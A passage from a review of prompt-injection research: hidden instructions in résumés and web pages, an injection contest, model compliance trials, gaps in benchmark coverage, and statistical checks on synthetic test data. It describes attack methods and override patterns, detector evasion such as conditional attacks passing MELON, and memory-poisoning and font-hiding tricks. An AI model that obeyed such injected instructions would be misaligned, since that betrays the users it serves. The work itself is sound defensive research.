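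This result probably does not depend much on the choice of filter. The first stage of the detector checks only appearance, so it should find a command in white text as easily as a list of skills in white text. The second stage checks wording, but a blunt order to a model is harder to excuse than a list of skills, so any bias there would probably make the detector flag instruction injections more often.

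The team also found no attacks of the kind that researchers produce by automated optimisation, which often look like meaningless strings of characters. The filter matters more for this result, because GPT-5 had to classify each hidden excerpt as manipulation or accident and could easily misclassify a meaningless string as debris from a file conversion. The search was therefore not well suited to finding such attacks, though they are probably rare in résumés, since an applicant would need technical skill and some knowledge of the target model.

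The oldest cases date from 2019, before language models were common in recruitment. Applicants were presumably trying to influence keyword searches. Zhang and colleagues count these résumés because the hidden text was relevant to hiring and deliberately concealed. The same résumé would affect a language model today, so it is useful for testing a detector, but it is not evidence that the applicant had a language model in mind.

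In the tracking systems, the rate stayed between 0.6% and 0.8% until the end of 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024 and fell to 0.67% in the second half of 2025. In the matching product, it fell from about 1.5% to about 1.0%. These figures show a peak followed by a decline, although the paper's abstract mentions a noticeable increase over the past one to two years. The estimated number of manipulated résumés continued to grow because total applications increased.

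The rise in 2024 is too large to be chance. If the half-year periods were of similar size, detections rose from about 60 to about 105. Zhang and colleagues attribute the rise to publicity about prompt injection, and the later decline to applicants' fear of being caught. The decline could also mean that applicants switched to methods that the rules do not detect, so detection counts alone cannot establish that attacks became less common.

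Differences between professions are also hard to interpret. Marketing staff had above-average rates in both sets, but some of the difference could come from false alarms. Decorative text in background colours was a common cause of these, and people in marketing may be more likely than most to submit heavily designed résumés.

### Three general-purpose detectors on real résumés

Zhang and colleagues also used their corpus to test three existing detectors of prompt injection, all of which read only extracted text. PromptGuard is a classifier trained on a large collection of attacks. DataSentinel is a language model with additional training to make it sensitive to injected instructions. PromptArmor asks a language model directly whether the text contains an injection. The test set had 10,000 résumés, 100 of them attacks:

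| Detector | Attacks flagged, of 100 | Harmless résumés flagged, of 9,900 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor | 7 | About 5 | 58.3% |
| PromptGuard | 5 | About 6 | 45.5% |
| DataSentinel | 87 | More than 9,000 | 0.9% |

The counts of harmless résumés are calculated from the published precision and recall. DataSentinel flagged 87% of the attacks, but it also flagged more than 90% of the harmless résumés. PromptArmor and PromptGuard raised few false alarms but missed nearly all the attacks. If the 100 attacks had the same mix as the rest of the matching product, about ten were instruction injections. PromptArmor's seven detections could therefore be most of the attacks it was designed to find, although the paper does not break down the results by type. Once extraction has removed the colour, a hidden list of programming languages looks the same as a visible one, so no detector can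 tell them apart.

The 100 attacks came from résumés that both of the team's detectors had flagged and a reviewer had confirmed. Attacks that only one detector found, about 29% of the estimated total, were excluded. Either detector would therefore have scored 100% recall on this set. The paper does not report that score, but it claims that its detectors outperform general ones. The evidence supports this claim for precision. For recall, it shows only that general detectors do badly on attacks the team's detectors can find, because the test included no attacks that the team's detectors miss.

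The harmless examples have a similar weakness. They came from the 61,151 résumés that neither detector had flagged, so up to about 290 of the 9,900 could contain undiscovered attacks. Such attacks would hardly change the result for DataSentinel. But PromptArmor and PromptGuard had only five or six apparent false alarms each, so their precision would rise noticeably if one or two of those were correct detections.

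### Searching the web for known phrases

Running a language model on every page on the web is too expensive, so Khodayari and colleagues searched for phrases. They collected typical wordings from research papers, company reports and published demonstrations, and identified recurring patterns, such as telling a model to disregard its instructions, adopt a new role or reveal its context. They then varied the verbs and nouns to produce 3,963 phrases. They searched about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 archive, or 1.2 billion URLs on 24.8 million hosts, using an algorithm that looks for all the phrases in one pass. They also queried Censys and Shodan, which scan internet addresses directly and can find servers that no page links to.

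| Source | Matches | Confirmed as injections | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 27,860 | 12,075 | 43% |
| Censys | 2,805 | 2,771 | 99% |
| Shodan | 541 | 541 | 100% |
| Total | 31,206 | 15,387 | 49% |

To confirm a match, reviewers considered the 1,000 characters around it and its position in the page. They grouped matches with the same wording and context, inspected a random sample of 1,000 groups, and gave similar matches the same label. They paid particular attention to hidden text and examined unresolved cases one by one. Two reviewers split the work and each checked 200 of the other's entries, but the paper does not report how often they agreed.

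Khodayari and colleagues counted every match in an HTTP header (the technical information a server sends before the page itself) as an injection, without having reviewers judge it. They reasoned that such wording has no ordinary purpose there. That is plausible, but it means that a rule determined the label of 7,887 instances, just over half the corpus. The rule also helps explain the very high confirmation rates for Censys and Shodan, where about three quarters of the confirmed instances were in headers.

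The confirmed injections in Common Crawl were on 9,676 pages, or about eight per million. After replacing variable parts such as numbers and topics, Khodayari and colleagues grouped the full corpus into 363 templates, 54 of which accounted for 95% of instances. The most common template, a request for random numbers, appeared 3,504 times. Another, which asks for a story, appeared 1,463 times but on only two hosts, while a third appeared 1,023 times on 1,018 hosts. Counting instances therefore gives the operators of those two hosts more weight than the thousand hosts with the third template. Counting hosts could also mislead, because the thousand hosts may have copied one configuration. The number of people who independently decided to write an injection is unknown, but it must be far below 15,387.

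Khodayari and colleagues report that 99% of the injections attempt a direct override, an instruction to the model to abandon its current task. They conclude that defenders should concentrate on override patterns first. But the phrases used to find the injections came largely from published attacks, and many are themselves orders to disregard earlier instructions, so a page that contains one will almost always count as an override. The search phrases did not completely determine the result, because the list also included phrases about roles and secrets, and only 78 confirmed instances contained no override. Still, a payload containing only praise for a product, or a polite request that an assistant mention it, would not have matched any phrase.

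The résumé study filtered for hidden text, and more than 90% of the attacks it found contained no command. The web search looked for familiar wording, so it could not have found such attacks, however common they are. Applicants and website owners may prefer different methods, but these two studies cannot show how much their preferences differ, because the studies searched for different features.

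The circularity also affects comparisons with constructed benchmarks. Khodayari and colleagues derived their search phrases from much the same literature that benchmark authors use, so any resemblance between a benchmark's attacks and those in the web corpus comes partly from this shared source. The wording of the corpus is therefore weak evidence that a benchmark is realistic. Other properties depend less on the phrases. For example, about 87% of the instances were invisible to a person viewing the page, although the large share in headers depends partly on the decision to include Censys and Shodan.

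Khodayari and colleagues call their results a lower bound for explicit, text-based injections. They note that they would miss disguised, implicit and non-English payloads, text in images, and sites that show an injection only to AI agents. These limits are sensible for an estimate of prevalence, and they apply equally to the 99% figure, which describes only attacks that could be found with the phrases.

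Google ran a similar search of several monthly Common Crawl archives, each with two to three billion pages, and published the results in April 2026. Its analysts searched for popular phrases, used Gemini to classify the intent behind the text and judge whether it seemed out of place, and reviewed the remaining cases by hand. They found pranks, attempts to promote businesses or keep AI agents away, and a small number of attempts to steal data or delete files. They considered some instructions benign, such as a request that AI summaries include relevant context for readers. Khodayari and colleagues would probably have counted such a request if it contained one of their phrases, because they count text that instructs a model whether or not the instruction is harmful.

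Google concluded that the attacks were unsophisticated and that attackers had not yet widely adopted advanced methods from recent research. However, its search was better at finding simple attacks because it began with popular phrases, and Gemini may have missed payloads that blended into the page. Google acknowledges that it might have missed unusual wording. It also reports a 32% increase in malicious cases between November 2025 and February 2026, but doesn't give the counts. A rise from 5,000 to 6,600 cases would be clear evidence of a trend, but a rise from 50 to 66, which is also 32%, would not.

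### Compliance with payloads from real pages

For their 5,200 compliance trials, Khodayari and colleagues drew 100 distinct texts from their corpus and one page containing each text. They asked 13 models to summarise each page in four formats: plain text, HTML, the complete server response, and a structured snapshot of the rendered page. Researchers read every output to check whether the model had followed the injected instruction and whether it had mentioned the injection.

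Models complied in 81 trials, or 1.6%. The rate was 3.9% for plain text, 1.1% for HTML and snapshots, and 0.2% for complete responses. Khodayari and colleagues suggest that markup helps a model recognise that a passage was hidden. They also warn that many trials with long formats failed because the page was too long for the model, with error rates of 20.3% for HTML and 25.8% for complete responses. Excluding the failed trials raises compliance only to about 1.4% for HTML and 0.3% for complete responses, so they explain little of the difference from plain text.

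Small models complied most often, in 4.2% of trials, compared with 1.2% for large models and 0.6% each for medium-sized and closed models. The two closed models mentioned the injection in a quarter of their trials, and the small models in about one in twenty. In six trials, a model identified the injected instruction and followed it anyway, for example by switching to German.

These trials have an advantage over most tests with constructed attacks because real website owners wrote both the payloads and the surrounding pages. But the task was artificial, and some payloads could not have a visible effect on it. A payload that tells a hiring system to give a candidate top marks can't do so when the model is only writing a summary, and a summary wouldn't show whether a model had followed a demand not to train on the page. Khodayari and colleagues note that other tasks could produce higher or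 lower rates.

Each distinct text also had the same chance of selection, whether it appeared once or a thousand times. The 1.6% is therefore an average over distinct texts, not the probability that an injection on a randomly chosen page will work. Because the 5,200 trials reuse the same 100 texts, they provide much less independent evidence about payloads than trials with 5,200 different texts would.

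### Attacks from a contest

Contests avoid the search problem because participants submit their attacks directly. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a public contest that ran in two phases between December 2024 and April 2025. Its 839 registered participants made 461,640 submissions, containing 208,095 distinct texts. Each submission was an email. To succeed, it had to reach a simulated assistant, get past the defences, and make the assistant send a message with specified content to a specified address. In the most complex of the four scenarios, the message also had to reveal a profit forecast from another email.

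The fixed goal limits what the data can show about attackers' aims, but it let the organisers check success automatically and compare defences fairly.

The contest rules encouraged persistence. Participants knew which defences they faced, learned after each attempt which steps had worked, and were not penalised for failing. Teams that eventually got past a language model judge failed an average of 506 times first, compared with 89 for a text classifier. By contrast, a job applicant usually submits one résumé and hears nothing about how the software processed it. The contest is therefore better evidence of what a determined attacker can achieve than of what ordinary applicants do.

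The prizes rewarded attacks on difficult targets. For each combination of scenario, model and defence, a team received

max(0.75, 0.95ᵏ) × 0.85ⁿ

points, where *k* is the number of teams that had solved it earlier and *n* is the total number that solved it. A team that was alone in solving a combination received 0.85 points. If 20 teams solved it, even the fastest received only 0.04. Participants therefore had good reason to work on combinations that nobody else could break.

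In the second phase, the organisers also blocked successful attacks from the first phase and close paraphrases of them, so contestants had to find new ones. Abdelnabi and colleagues present the resulting diversity as a strength, which it is for testing a defence. However, attacks on the web are much less diverse. Website owners can copy a payload as often as they like, and 54 templates account for nearly all the attacks found there.

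Even here, labels are uncertain, because some participants sent harmless messages to see how the defences reacted. In the first phase, 25,323 distinct texts made the assistant call its email tool, which is strong evidence that they were attacks. A language model labelled most of the rest and marked 17% of them as unclear. The share was 43% in the second phase, when participants faced stronger defences. Their attacks may have become more like ordinary office email, which would make them harder to label as well as to detect. Abdelnabi and colleagues checked 200 of the automatic labels and agreed with 198.

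Abdelnabi and colleagues later replayed attacks from the contest against models that had not taken part. The attacks triggered an unauthorised tool call in 58% of cases with GPT-4o, 47% with GPT-5 mini and 22.8% with GPT-5. Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, failed in 32% of cases, compared with under 5% on benchmarks such as AgentDojo. They conclude that benchmarks with a few fixed templates make models look safer than they are. The comparison supports this, but it does not isolate the effect of human authorship, because the tasks and tools also differed. The replay did not require attacks to escape a detector, so its rates are not comparable with the contest's success rate of under 1%.

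Because the organisers kept every submission, the contest also shows how selection by a detector changes a corpus. In the first phase, the defences flagged about 183,000 submissions, and 34,000 of these (19%) triggered the tool. Of the 180,000 that reached the model unflagged, only 7,200 (4%) did. A corpus of only the flagged submissions would therefore have a success rate almost five times that of the unflagged ones. Harmless test messages among the unflagged submissions account for some of the gap. Abdelnabi and colleagues see the gap as a trade-off, in which wording that evades a detector is also less likely to make the model act. If the same is true of résumés and web pages, the attacks researchers have missed differ from those they have collected, and may well be weaker.

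## Which attacks a benchmark covers and which it leaves out

The authors' choice of techniques determines what a constructed benchmark leaves out, as the filter does for a corpus of real attacks. Coverage is the share of a stated space of attack properties that the benchmark's examples exercise. For instance, the 16 attacks by Mu and colleagues cover their whole grid of content and position. Testing the same attacks on ten times as many résumés would add examples without increasing coverage.

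Coverage also differs from the technique mix, because one example is enough to cover a technique. If Augey and colleagues had made 90% of their payloads blunt commands instead of half, they would have changed the mix but still covered all five of their categories.

### Pairwise coverage

A benchmark can include every property on a list and still miss important combinations, because some defences fail only when two properties occur together. Software testers have the same problem. *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2012), a report for the US standards agency NIST, describes ways to measure how many combinations a set of tests includes. These measures apply to any set of tests, even one designed without combinations in mind, so researchers can use them on existing benchmarks.

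Suppose that an attack has three properties with two possible values each. It is visible or hidden, it acts always or only under a condition, and it leaves the agent's memory alone or changes it. Three properties form three pairs, and each pair has four combinations of values, which makes 12 in all. Here are two imaginary benchmarks of four attacks each:

| | Benchmark A | Benchmark B |
|---|---|---|
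| Attack 1 | Visible, unconditional, memory unchanged | Visible, unconditional, memory unchanged |
| Attack 2 | Hidden, unconditional, memory unchanged | Hidden, conditional, memory unchanged |
| Attack 3 | Visible, conditional, memory unchanged | Hidden, unconditional, memory changed |
| Attack 4 | Visible, unconditional, memory changed | Visible, conditional, memory changed |
| Pairwise combinations covered | 9 of 12 | 12 of 12 |

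Both benchmarks contain every individual value, but A has no attack that combines any two of the three unusual properties: being hidden, being conditional and changing memory. Adding more attacks of the same four types would not fill these gaps. B covers every pair of values but has no attack with all three properties, and a check of pairwise coverage would not reveal that gap.

In ordinary software, such omissions matter, but less than leaving out pairs. LogiGear Magazine's *Combinatorial Software Testing* reports that in one web server, a single value triggered about 40% of failures, an interaction of two values another 30%, and three or fewer values almost 90% in total. Tests of every pair could therefore miss about 30% of the failures. Attacks on language models may follow a different pattern, since attackers can combine properties deliberately.

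### Nine properties of prompt injections

In *The Devil is in the Context*, Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026) apply this method to prompt injection. They describe an attack by nine properties, each with two categories. They include a property only if the others cannot fully express it and it affects what a defence has to observe or do.

| Property | Simpler category | More demanding category |
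|---|---|---|
| Source | Untrusted by the system | Trusted by the system |
| Fragmentation | One payload | Several payloads that work together |
| Visibility | Visible to the user | Hidden |
| Readability | Readable as it stands | Needs decoding or translation |
| Condition | Always active | Active only if a condition holds |
| Agent's memory or settings | Unchanged | Changed for future tasks |
| Topic | Unrelated to the user's task | Related to the user's task |
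| Intended effect | Changes which actions the agent takes | Changes only the content of actions or answers |
| User's task | Disrupted | Completed as well |

Several of these properties depend on more than the payload. For example, a document may contain an instruction to send a completed report to a certain address. An agent that sends the report has followed an injection if the user asked for a summary of the document, but has fulfilled a legitimate request if the user asked it to carry out the document's instructions.

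Chang and colleagues therefore label the payload together with the user's task and the system. Topic, intended effect and what happens to the user's task can't be judged without knowing the task, and source, visibility and changes to memory depend on the system. Only fragmentation, readability and condition can be judged from the payload alone, so a collection of payloads without that context has no definite coverage of the other six properties.

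### The audit of nine benchmarks

For their audit, Chang and colleagues labelled the smallest unit for which they had enough information. In AgentDojo, that unit was each combination of a user's task and an attacker's goal. In IPIArena, which comes from a public contest with 41 scenarios, they labelled individual attacks. In LLMail-Inject, they labelled only the four scenarios, not the contestants' texts. The complete AgentPI dataset was not public, so they relied on its published description. They marked a property as unknown when a benchmark did not provide enough information about it, as with the trust status of sources in AgentDojo.

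The audit may understate LLMail-Inject's coverage because it labels each scenario as a whole. If a contestant wrote a conditional or encoded attack, that label would not record it.

Most of the benchmarks concentrate on visible, readable, unconditional attacks that arrive in one payload and do not target the agent's memory. The less common categories come mainly from benchmarks built to study them. StepJack splits attacks across several payloads, Sleeper Memory and Trojan Hippo plant instructions in an agent's memory, and DualView examines trusted sources.

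The nine properties have 144 pairwise combinations of categories, and 19 of them (13%) appear in none of the nine benchmarks. Of the 36 combinations that join two of the more demanding categories, 15 are missing (42%), compared with 4 of the other 108 (4%). Benchmark A shows the same pattern, which would arise if each specialised benchmark added one unusual property to an otherwise ordinary attack.

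The gaps look larger if a pair of properties counts as fully covered only when all four of its combinations appear. Those 15 missing combinations belong to 15 different pairs, so at most 21 of the 36 pairs (58%) are fully covered. For comparison, NIST describes a test set for a spacecraft system with 82 variables that fully covered 82% of pairs, although it was not designed to cover them all.

The number of examples has little influence on these figures. Chang and colleagues also label six publicly documented attacks on real products, chosen for their differences. One used an ordinary-looking document about Albert Einstein. Microsoft's Copilot summarised the document as requested and asked whether the summary was helpful, and the user's answer caused Copilot to store a malicious instruction that affected later conversations. By their labels, these six attacks cover 108 of the 144 combinations,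 or 75%, compared with 87% for the nine benchmarks together. The comparison is approximate because the audit treats encoded attacks as a special case, on the grounds that anyone can encode an existing payload.

In principle, six suitably chosen attacks could cover all 144 combinations. Even then, the results would be weak evidence of how well a defence handles each combination, because a single success or failure is a poor estimate of a rate.

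Coverage also depends on the taxonomy used to measure it. The taxonomy classifies injected instructions, so it has no obvious place for the data injections that make up over 90% of detected attacks in real résumés. A benchmark could cover all 144 combinations without including a hidden list of skills. The taxonomy also groups white text, tiny type and text beyond the edge of the page as "hidden", although a detector may recognise one of these and miss another. The boundaries between categories are also partly conventional. Chang and colleagues treat booking a hotel and booking a flight as different topics, but a travel company might reasonably treat them as one.

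### Forty rewritten attacks

Chang and colleagues tested whether the gaps matter by pairing each of the 40 user tasks in AgentDojo's office environment with a randomly chosen attack. A language model then rewrote each case so that the attack was conditional, related to the user's task, and aimed only at the content of an action or answer. An automatic classifier accepted 35 of the new cases on the first attempt and the other five within three attempts.

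None of the original attacks succeeded against an agent running GPT-5.6 Luna, with or without added defences. Of the rewritten attacks, 7 of 40 (17.5%) succeeded without a defence, which is unlikely to be chance. The results for the defences varied:

- MELON let 8 attacks through, one more than no defence at all. It runs the agent again with the user's task masked and compares its behaviour in the two runs. An attack that waits for a particular request stays inactive in the masked run, so the comparison may not reveal it.
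- PromptArmor and a small text classifier let 3 through each. With PromptArmor the agent still completed 90% of the users' tasks, but with the classifier only 40%.
- CaMeL, which separates planning from the reading of untrusted text, let 1 through, but the agent completed only 27.5% of the tasks.

With so few cases, the differences between 7 and 8 successes and between 1 and 3 are not meaningful. The contrast between the original and rewritten attacks is more convincing, but its size should be interpreted cautiously. Chang and colleagues chose Luna partly because it had resisted all the original attacks, so the success rate could only stay at zero or rise. Attack success also rose from 5% to 25% with Llama 3.3 70B and from 0% to 45% with GPT-4o mini, so the contrast does not depend only on the choice of Luna.

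The experiment shows that the original 40 attacks made these agents look safer than they were, but it doesn't establish that the missing combination of properties was the cause. The rewriting changed three properties at once, and sometimes also the user's task and the criterion for success. It may also have made the attacker's goals milder. In one of the paper's separate examples of rewriting, the original attack tells the agent to email all the user's files to a stranger, while the version that changes only content asks it to add a false support contact to its answer. A model might follow the second request because it looks less harmful.

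### Publication as a biased sample

The gaps could also reflect a bias in the publications that benchmarks draw on. Researchers have an incentive to publish new attacks that demonstrably work, whereas real attackers may prefer cheap and familiar ones. A benchmark based on papers would then overrepresent ingenious attacks.

The audit only partly supports the first premise. Several specialised benchmarks introduce a property that earlier ones neglected, as one would expect if novelty helps a paper get published. But plain, direct commands still dominate most of the benchmarks, so they are hardly underrepresented. Data injection, such as hiding a list of skills in a résumé, is a better example of neglect. Zhang and colleagues note that earlier research had suggested most of the instruction injections they found in résumés, but had not systematically examined data injections. Hiding a list of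 skills is an old trick, and perhaps few researchers thought it worth a paper. The neglect was not total, since Mu and colleagues had tested invisible keywords and fabricated experience in 2025.

*Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (2026) warns that capable attackers may never disclose their successful attacks. Publications could therefore lack some of the most effective attacks as well as the most ordinary ones, and a benchmark based on them could be both too easy and too exotic.

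The evidence is better for the second premise, that attackers prefer familiar methods. About 60% of the instruction injections in résumés combined several known techniques, and about 28% were bare requests, such as a demand to be hired. Applicants were apparently assembling stock phrases rather than inventing methods. Website owners also copy one another. Khodayari and colleagues found injections in nine kinds of HTTP header, but one, X-AI, accounted for more than 80% of the cases. Google also found few sophisticated published attacks on the web.

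All of this evidence comes from attacks that researchers were able to find, and most of the attackers had little at stake. A job applicant who wants an interview has no reason to spend weeks on a new technique, but a thief who wants a company's financial records might. The evidence that attackers prefer familiar methods is therefore strong for résumés and public web pages, but much weaker for targeted attacks.

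### Simple and complex attack instructions

Familiar methods would be a poor choice for a benchmark if they seldom worked. *Rethinking Assessments of Prompt Injection Attacks* (Cui, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared five simple attack instructions with 16 complex ones, all meant to make a model carry out an attacker's task. The simple instructions came from a published test framework and used devices such as a line break or a false claim that the original task was complete. Fifteen of the complex ones came from an online game and a public dataset, and typically involved invented roles or scenarios. An optimisation program produced the other.

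Cui and colleagues tried each instruction with 185 attacker's goals in 37 applications. Seven applications were standard laboratory tasks, such as spam detection, and 30 used the developers' instructions from real custom chatbots. An attack succeeded if another language model judged the answer relevant to the attacker's task and not a refusal. The table gives average success rates for Llama 3, Mixtral and GPT-4o mini, separating goals that the models' usage policies permit from those they prohibit:

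| Application | Attacker's goal | Simple instructions | Complex instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real chatbot | Permitted | 62.3% | 42.7% |
| Real chatbot | Prohibited | 17.4% | 11.2% |
| Laboratory task | Permitted | 36.8% | 18.0% |
| Laboratory task | Prohibited | 9.6% | 4.7% |

Simple instructions succeeded more often than complex ones in all four settings, for each model. They also did better in a later test with GPT-5 mini, 32.1% against 21.7%. Elaborate scenarios did worse even for prohibited goals, where they are supposed to help. A benchmark limited to the complex instructions would have made all these models look safer.

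Cui and colleagues suggest that developers have trained models to resist well-known complex attacks, and that simple attacks resemble ordinary requests. Their measurements of attention in Llama 3 are compatible with this. Complex instructions drew more of the model's attention away from its original task than simple ones but succeeded less often, perhaps because the model recognised them as attacks. Length could also explain the difference in attention, since a longer text gives the model more to attend to.

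If training is the explanation, publishing an attack weakens it by giving developers examples to train on. An attack's success in the original paper would then be a poor guide to how well it works a few years later.

The comparison has limits as a test of publication bias. Both groups of instructions were already public, so the comparison is not between published attacks and real ones. The optimised attack was also at a disadvantage, because the program had no access to the developer's instructions and tuned its text only to Llama 3. More importantly, an average over 16 complex instructions represents an attacker who picks one at random, whereas a persistent attacker would keep the best one. With GPT-4o mini, several complex instructions ranked near the top, while one of the simple ones came thirteenth.

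The applications affected success rates as much as the instructions did. With GPT-5 mini, attacks succeeded in 28.3% of trials on real chatbots but only 6.6% on laboratory tasks. The real chatbots used authentic developers' instructions, but Cui and colleagues avoided testing live products for ethical reasons. They attribute much of the gap to how open the task is. A companion chatbot that will discuss anything was the most vulnerable, while a spam filter limited to two answers and a real chatbot with a narrow technical job largely ignored injections. Openness is not among the nine properties in the taxonomy, so two benchmarks could have identical pairwise coverage and very different success rates.

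### When to include a rare technique

A benchmark limited to common attacks would be of little help against new ones, because a technique can be published before attackers use it. *EchoLeak* (2025) recounts that researchers demonstrated in 2023 how hidden text on a web page could make a chatbot override its rules. Such attacks remained largely theoretical, with no confirmed breaches, until the exploit that the paper describes, which worked against a product in use. This exploit does not show that criminals have adopted the technique, but a benchmark restricted to confirmed breaches would have left the technique out during the two years when developers could have prepared for it.

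The résumé data contain a weaker hint of change. The share of instruction injections was about twice as high in the recent set as in the older one, which Zhang and colleagues interpret as possible growth. But the two sets came from different products, so a difference in applicants may explain the gap. Zhang and colleagues also warn that optimised attacks may yet appear.

Whether to include a rare technique depends largely on why it is rare. If it is rare because it is new or because attackers have not needed it yet, it belongs in the benchmark, especially if they could adopt it easily. For example, encoding a payload takes seconds, so attackers could switch to it as soon as a defence began to block plain text. A technique that requires repeated access to the target model is less useful to a job applicant with one chance to submit a résumé, but it could be worth the effort against an email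 assistant that thousands of companies use. If a technique is rare because it no longer works on current systems, a few examples are enough to check that it still fails.

Sometimes a technique only appears rare, so researchers should not give it less weight because of a search that would probably have missed it.

The weight given to each technique also depends on the purpose of the test. If the aim is to find weaknesses that an adaptive attacker could exploit, it doesn't matter how common a technique is now, and each one needs its own result. A single example is enough to include a technique but not to measure its success rate reliably. Even if none of 40 attacks succeeded, the true rate could still be about 7%. If the aim is to estimate how many of today's attacks would get through, each technique should count in proportion to its share of real attacks. With equal quotas, a rare technique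 would affect the average as much as one a thousand times more common. An estimate of expected damage must also include severity, because one successful theft of company records may do more damage than a thousand pranks.

Benchmark developers may have good reasons to leave a technique out, for example because their test environment has no persistent memory. Chang and colleagues ask them to disclose and explain such exclusions, and to report which categories occur and which occur together. Without this information, users cannot tell whether a defence withstood a technique or never faced it.

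## How constructed examples can be checked against real documents

A benchmark can be realistic in one respect and artificial in another. Researchers therefore need to check separately whether the carrier resembles real documents, whether the payload resembles what real attackers write, whether it is placed and concealed as they would do it, and whether the prevalence of attacks and the mix of techniques match those found in practice.

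*LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) tests how hidden instructions affect language models that review scientific papers. Its carriers are real papers, and its payload begins with an order to disregard earlier instructions, as many real ones do. A custom font hides the payload by changing the shape drawn for each character code, so a person may see a copyright notice at the top of the paper while extraction software returns the command. Researchers known to have hidden instructions in their own manuscripts used white or microscopic text instead. The test set therefore matches real attacks well in carrier and payload but poorly in placement.

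How much a difference from real documents matters depends on what the test is for. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* isolates the payload's effect by comparing reviews of the same papers with and without it, using the same models and prompts. A model that receives only extracted text gets the same command whether a font or white ink hid it, but a detector that looks for white text would find nothing in these files. The command's position can also affect the model. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026), a review of research on manipulated peer review, cites studies in which placement and layout changed how well an attack worked.

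### Comparing measurable properties

The simplest check compares constructed and real documents on properties that a program can measure, such as length, page count, fonts, the software that produced the file, and the number of content streams. For a number such as page count, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test uses the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. If every constructed document has one page but only 40% of the real ones do, the gap is 60 percentage points. For a category such as the software that produced the file, researchers can compare the share of documents in each category.

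Checking constructed examples against real documents requires the original files, which are hard to obtain. Augey and colleagues used real résumés, but only their extracted text, so nobody could compare fonts or file structure. Removing personal details can also distort the comparison, because software that rewrites a PDF may rearrange the file and replace the name of the program that created it. Some of the differences between the real and constructed files would then come from the anonymising software.

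Comparing constructed and real documents one property at a time is not enough, because each property can match while their combinations do not. Suppose a real collection consists of long manuscripts in one typeface and short résumés in many. A constructed set with long résumés and short manuscripts could still have the right lengths and typefaces overall, so it would pass every separate comparison.

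Some real harmless files contain hidden text by accident, such as the watermark fragments among hireEZ's résumés. Figures from Zhang and colleagues imply that about 0.9% of harmless résumés contain such text. A synthetic set can easily omit these accidents, and the omission would make a hidden-text detector look more precise than it is.

### The classifier two-sample test

Instead of choosing properties in advance, researchers can train a classifier to tell constructed documents from real ones. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, analyse this method, which the statistician Jerome Friedman had introduced in 2003. It has five steps:

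1. Take equal numbers of real and constructed documents, and label the real ones 0 and the constructed ones 1.
2. Shuffle them and divide them into a training set and a held-out set.
3. Train a classifier *f* on the training set, so that *f*(*x*) estimates the probability that document *x* is constructed.
4. Label each held-out document as constructed if *f*(*x*) is greater than 1/2, and calculate the accuracy *t*, the share of correct labels.
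5. Calculate how likely an accuracy this high would be if both sets came from the same distribution.

If the two sets really are indistinguishable, the classifier can only guess. Each held-out document is then like a toss of a fair coin, and the number of correct labels among *n* documents follows a binomial distribution with probability 1/2. A single toss has a variance of 1/4, so the average of *n* tosses has a variance of 1/(4*n*). For large *n*, the accuracy is therefore approximately normal with mean 1/2 and variance 1/(4*n*), and the distance from chance in standard deviations is

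*z* = (*t* − 1/2) / √(1/(4*n*)) = 2√*n* (*t* − 1/2).

With 400 held-out documents, the accuracy expected from guessing is 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.025. An accuracy of 0.57, or 228 correct labels, is 0.07 higher, which gives *z* = 0.07/0.025 = 2.8. Guessing would produce a result at least this high only about 0.3% of the time, so the researchers would reject the hypothesis that the sets are the same.

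The calculation assumes that the held-out documents are independent of one another and of the training set. Constructed files often are not, because many share a carrier or a payload. Researchers should therefore keep related files on the same side of the split, as in any test of a detector.

The test can also show how the constructed documents differ from real ones. Researchers can read the documents that the classifier labels with most confidence, or inspect the features it weights most heavily. Lopez-Paz and Oquab did this with articles from a machine learning conference. The words most typical of statistical learning theory included fragments of "inequality" and "hypothesis", while those for Bayesian inference included "infer" and "Markov". If page count turned out to be the most important feature for a set of constructed PDFs, its makers would know to correct the page counts.

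Accuracy discards some information, because a document that the classifier rates as 51% likely to be constructed counts the same as one it rates at 99%. *Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability* (2019) uses the probabilities themselves. If *f*(*x*) is the classifier's probability that document *x* is constructed, and there are equal numbers of constructed and real documents, then *f*(*x*)/(1 − *f*(*x*)) estimates how many times more common documents like *x* are among the constructed ones than among the real ones. A test based on this ratio approximates the classical likelihood ratio test.

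### What a rejection or a pass means

A rejection shows that the sets differ, but not that the difference matters. Because *z* grows with the number of documents, even a tiny difference becomes significant in a large sample. With 40,000 held-out documents, an accuracy of 51% gives *z* = 4, although the classifier is wrong almost half the time. Researchers should therefore report the accuracy as well as the significance.

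A classifier can distinguish constructed examples from real ones perfectly by detecting a trivial trace. Lopez-Paz and Oquab tested images from generative adversarial networks, programs that learn to produce pictures resembling a set of examples. Classifiers that compared raw pixels told real from generated images almost perfectly, however good the pictures looked, because the generated ones contained faint checkerboard patterns. Lopez-Paz and Oquab then converted all the images into features from a network trained on ordinary photographs and repeated the tests. This time the results differed between generators. They thought the resulting ranking could help researchers choose a generator, though they had no objective measure of image quality to check it against.

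A generator's name in the metadata of every constructed file would be the PDF equivalent of a checkerboard. A classifier that reads metadata would distinguish constructed files from real ones with 100% accuracy. The name would not affect an attack detector that reads only extracted text, but it could affect one that examines the whole file. The test is therefore most informative when the classifier receives the same input as the detector being evaluated.

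Real collections also differ from each other, so a classifier's success in telling two sets apart does not prove that one is artificial. Lopez-Paz and Oquab compared real conference articles from four fields, with 138 to 394 held-out articles per comparison. Their neural network test detected the difference between fields in all 500 trials of each of five pairings, and wrongly reported a difference in only 0.2% of trials when both samples came from the same field. For résumés, a useful baseline would be how accurately a classifier separates those from hireEZ's matching product from those in its tracking systems. If it separated constructed résumés from either collection no more accurately, the constructed résumés would be about as close to real ones as the two real collections are to each other.

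A pass is even harder to interpret, because the classifier may be too weak to detect a difference. In another experiment, Lopez-Paz and Oquab drew numbers from two distributions of different shapes and scaled them to have the same mean and variance. A classical test that compares average ranks did worst of all the methods because the average ranks were the same, but other tests found the difference. Similarly, a classifier that only counts words can't detect that every payload is at the same coordinates on the page.

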